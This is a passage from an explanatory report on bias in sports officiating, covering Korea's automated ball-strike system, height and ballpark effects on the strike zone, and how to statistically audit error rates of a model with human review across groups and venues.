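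Before ABS, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike against a star batter than against another batter on a pitch in the same place. The difference fell to 0.4 points in the first ABS season and 0.2 in the third. The exact size of the bias is uncertain, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when pitches are grouped into larger areas or stars are defined more narrowly. Its estimated value was about 0.9 runs per star batter per season.

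This is much less than earlier research suggested. Song, Paulsen and a colleague attributed a decline in leading hitters' results to the loss of umpires' favouritism, a finding that Popular Science reported. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* found a similar decline when comparing the ABS seasons with 2023 alone. Adding 2022 to the comparison reduced the decline by about three-quarters, and the rest could be due to chance. Star hitters seem to have had an unusually good 2023.

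The study found no sign that Korean umpires favoured the home team, but some of their other habits affected calls more than a batter's fame did. Umpires called strikes on close pitches 6.1 percentage points more often when the batter was ahead in the count and 6.7 points less often when he had two strikes, so they tended to help whichever player was losing the contest. They called strikes on 21.5% of pitches just beyond the inside edge when a left-handed pitcher faced a left-handed batter, compared with 32% to 43% in other match-ups. Under ABS, the rate was between 39% and 42% in every match-up. In their earlier study of Korean games, Lee and colleagues found that the difference between left- and right-handed batters on inside pitches had disappeared by 2024, and that individual umpires' strike zones differed and changed from year to year.

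Under human umpires, some catchers also earned extra strikes by the way they caught the ball. A catcher one standard deviation better than average at this gained his team about 4.5 runs a season. Under ABS, the estimated differences between catchers were worth about 0.7 runs and looked like chance.

Letting the umpire's call stand on the closest pitches would bring back only part of these effects. A band of 0.24 inch (6 mm) on each side of the edge would cover about 11% of the border area in the Korean study. If favouritism were spread evenly over the border area, a star batter would regain about 0.1 runs per season. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since umpires probably favour stars most on the pitches they are least sure about. It would still be tiny, and a league considering such a band should worry more about the umpires' accuracy than favouritism.

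That reasoning may not carry over to football, where a single penalty can decide a match. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* lists earlier studies of several sports that found officials' decisions were influenced by race, nationality, status and the home crowd. Lee and colleagues reviewed the research for their study of the 2026 MLB season and conclude that video assistant referees have reduced home bias in football without eliminating it. This is not surprising, since video assistants are also people and the on-field referee makes the final decision.

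The type of referral affects which biases return. A reviewer in a distant office may be biased too, but crowd noise can't influence someone who watches with the sound off. Earlier research cited in the Korean study found that favouritism fell when referees became full-time professionals, and when they learned that they were biased.

### Height and ballpark under Korean ABS

Korea's automated ball-strike system (ABS) sets the top and bottom of the zone as fixed percentages of each batter's height. Umpires had adjusted for height much less, calling the top of the zone at about 102 cm above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest. ABS raised the top to 110 cm for the tallest group. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, each extra centimetre of height increased a batter's strike rate on high pitches by 0.75 percentage points relative to shorter batters,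 or 7.5 points for a batter 10 cm taller than a team-mate.

The effect on results was too small to detect. An extra ten centimetres of height raised a batter's estimated chance of reaching two strikes by 0.6 points and lowered his estimated chance of reaching three balls by 0.3 points. The data rule out effects much larger than 2 points. Batters let fewer than one high pitch go by in every two turns at bat, so the new zone seldom affected them.

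Whether ABS treats tall batters unfairly depends on which strike zone is taken as correct. Umpires had given tall batters a relatively small zone. If the league's rule is the standard, those calls were wrong and ABS removed an unearned advantage, but if the standard is the zone players were used to, ABS introduced a bias against height. An audit can measure the change, but the league and the players have to choose the standard. The MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison* also told American players that a zone based on individual height would not affect everyone equally.

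The Korean league may change the zone again. Park Hae-min, the new head of the players' association, said on 1 December 2026 that he had heard the league would lower the top of the zone next year (길, 2026, *선수협 박해민 신임 회장, 첫 과제는 ABS*). He wants players to discuss the plan early in spring training so that the league can try the new zone in exhibition games. Players may struggle to agree, because batters and pitchers have opposite interests, and players' interests also depend on height.

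If the league lowered the top of the strike zone by one percentage point of batter height, the edge would drop by 1.7 cm for a batter 170 cm tall and by 1.9 cm for one 190 cm tall. This would help batters in general but do almost nothing about the difference between tall and short ones. To remove that difference, the league would have to make the top edge depend less on height.

Park Min-woo, captain of the NC Dinos, complained to reporters in May 2026 that the league adds 3 cm to everyone's height to allow for spikes. He said he had learned of this only in the third year of ABS. At the current percentages, this would raise the top of every batter's zone by about 1.7 cm and the bottom by 0.8 cm. The allowance treats batters alike, but players can't check a measurement they don't know about. Publishing the heights that ABS uses would easily fix this.

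Players also say the zone differs between ballparks, which the league denies. *KBO touts accuracy of automated ball-strike system following tests* (Yoo, 2024) describes the league's main evidence, an accuracy test it ran at all nine parks in April 2024. Officials fired balls from a pitching machine into a memory-foam board with the zone drawn on it, then compared the marks with the positions ABS reported. The league concluded that ABS was making consistent calls.

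The average vertical errors of 6.7 mm at Jamsil and 2.5 mm in Daegu don't include direction, but a park's average shift up or down can't be larger than its average error. The zones at the two parks therefore differed in height by at most about 9 mm during the test, an eighth of the width of a ball. That is enough to change close calls, but most batters would struggle to see it.

The test does not measure changes from one day to the next. The club official quoted by Kim said that at some parks the coordinates move from series to series or even daily, so a pitch on the outside corner one day may register further inside the next. He called Gocheok Dome the most accurate park, which the league's test supports for vertical accuracy but not for horizontal. Clubs compare ABS with other trackers and treat one of them, TrackMan, as correct, so some of the movement they see may be TrackMan's error.

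The league could settle the dispute with a small test. If errors vary as much as they did in its earlier test, about 20 shots into the foam board at each of two parks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mm difference between the parks. Repeating the shots on several days would show whether the zone moves. According to Yoo, operators already test the tracking four hours before every game, so the league may have suitable data. It should publish the average error and its direction for each park and date.

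A strike zone that is shifted at one ballpark affects both teams in a game, but the home team plays half its season there and has more time to learn the zone's edges. The automated ball-strike system (ABS) could therefore be consistent within every game and still give visiting teams a small disadvantage.

### An audit by group and venue

An audit should follow each group's calls through the whole procedure, because figures from a single stage can mislead. The table continues the example of competitions A and B, assuming reviewers decide 90% of referred cases correctly, whatever the model's answer.

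| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model right, all incidents | 90% | 80% |
| Referral rate | 20% | 20% |
| Model right, incidents it ruled on | 97.5% | 81.3% |
| Reversal rate (referred cases in which the reviewer rejected the model's answer) | 42% | 30% |
| Final error rate | 4% | 17% |

Only the final error rate shows how much worse off the teams in B are, because the referral rates are equal and the reversal rate is lower in B. The reversal rate is lower because the model referred so few of its mistakes there, not because it was more reliable. Of the 170 wrong rulings in B, 150 never reached a reviewer, so an audit of only referred or challenged cases would miss nearly all of them. The auditor also has to draw a random sample of the model's confident rulings from every group.

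The same table should have rows for each venue and for the differences most likely to matter in the sport, such as home and away teams, famous and lesser-known players, left- and right-handers, and tall and short batters. Two more columns would cover the other complaints by showing the share of correctable mistakes that each group got corrected and how often the same incident got a different ruling when the auditor resubmitted it.

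Small differences need surprisingly large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.8 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 4% and 17% takes about 80 incidents per group, but detecting one between 4% and 6% takes about 1,900. Detecting a gap as small as the Korean umpires' 1.5 percentage points of favouritism, on pitches that are strikes about half the time, takes about 17,000 pitches per group. The researchers could detect it because they had 200,588 border pitches from five seasons.

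Football has far fewer cases. Suppose reviewers award a penalty in 50% of the home team's disputed incidents and 44% of the visitors'. An auditor would need about 1,100 incidents for home teams and 1,100 for visitors to detect the difference reliably. The top Dutch division had 98 VAR interventions of all kinds in the 2020/21 season, so at that rate it would need more than 20 seasons to collect enough. Leagues that use the same procedure should pool their data. Until they do, a league that finds no significant home bias in one season should also report the range of bias consistent with its data, since that range will usually include worrying levels of bias.

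Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If an auditor tests nine ballparks against a fixed standard at the 5% level and all nine meet it, there is still a 37% chance that at least one will appear to fail. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* adjusts for the number of tests it ran, and after the adjustment an apparent rise in star batters' strikeouts was no longer statistically significant. In a league audit, the simplest safeguard is to retest any group or venue that appears to fail, using new data.

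For judgement calls, the auditor also needs a reference panel that does not share the bias under investigation. A panel that hears the home crowd may make the same mistakes as the referee, and the audit would then count those mistakes as correct rulings. The auditor can easily remove the sound and the score from the clips. Hiding which team is at home is harder, but the auditor can use panel members from another country who don't know the clubs.

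The league should decide before the season how large a gap would require action and what to do about it. A constant shift at one ballpark calls for recalibration, while confident errors like those in competition B call for retraining, because a modest change in the threshold would catch few of them. Until the vendor has retrained the model, the league could send every incident in B to the reviewers. If the reviewers stayed 90% accurate, the final error rate would fall from 17% to 10%, but they would have five times as many cases to decide.
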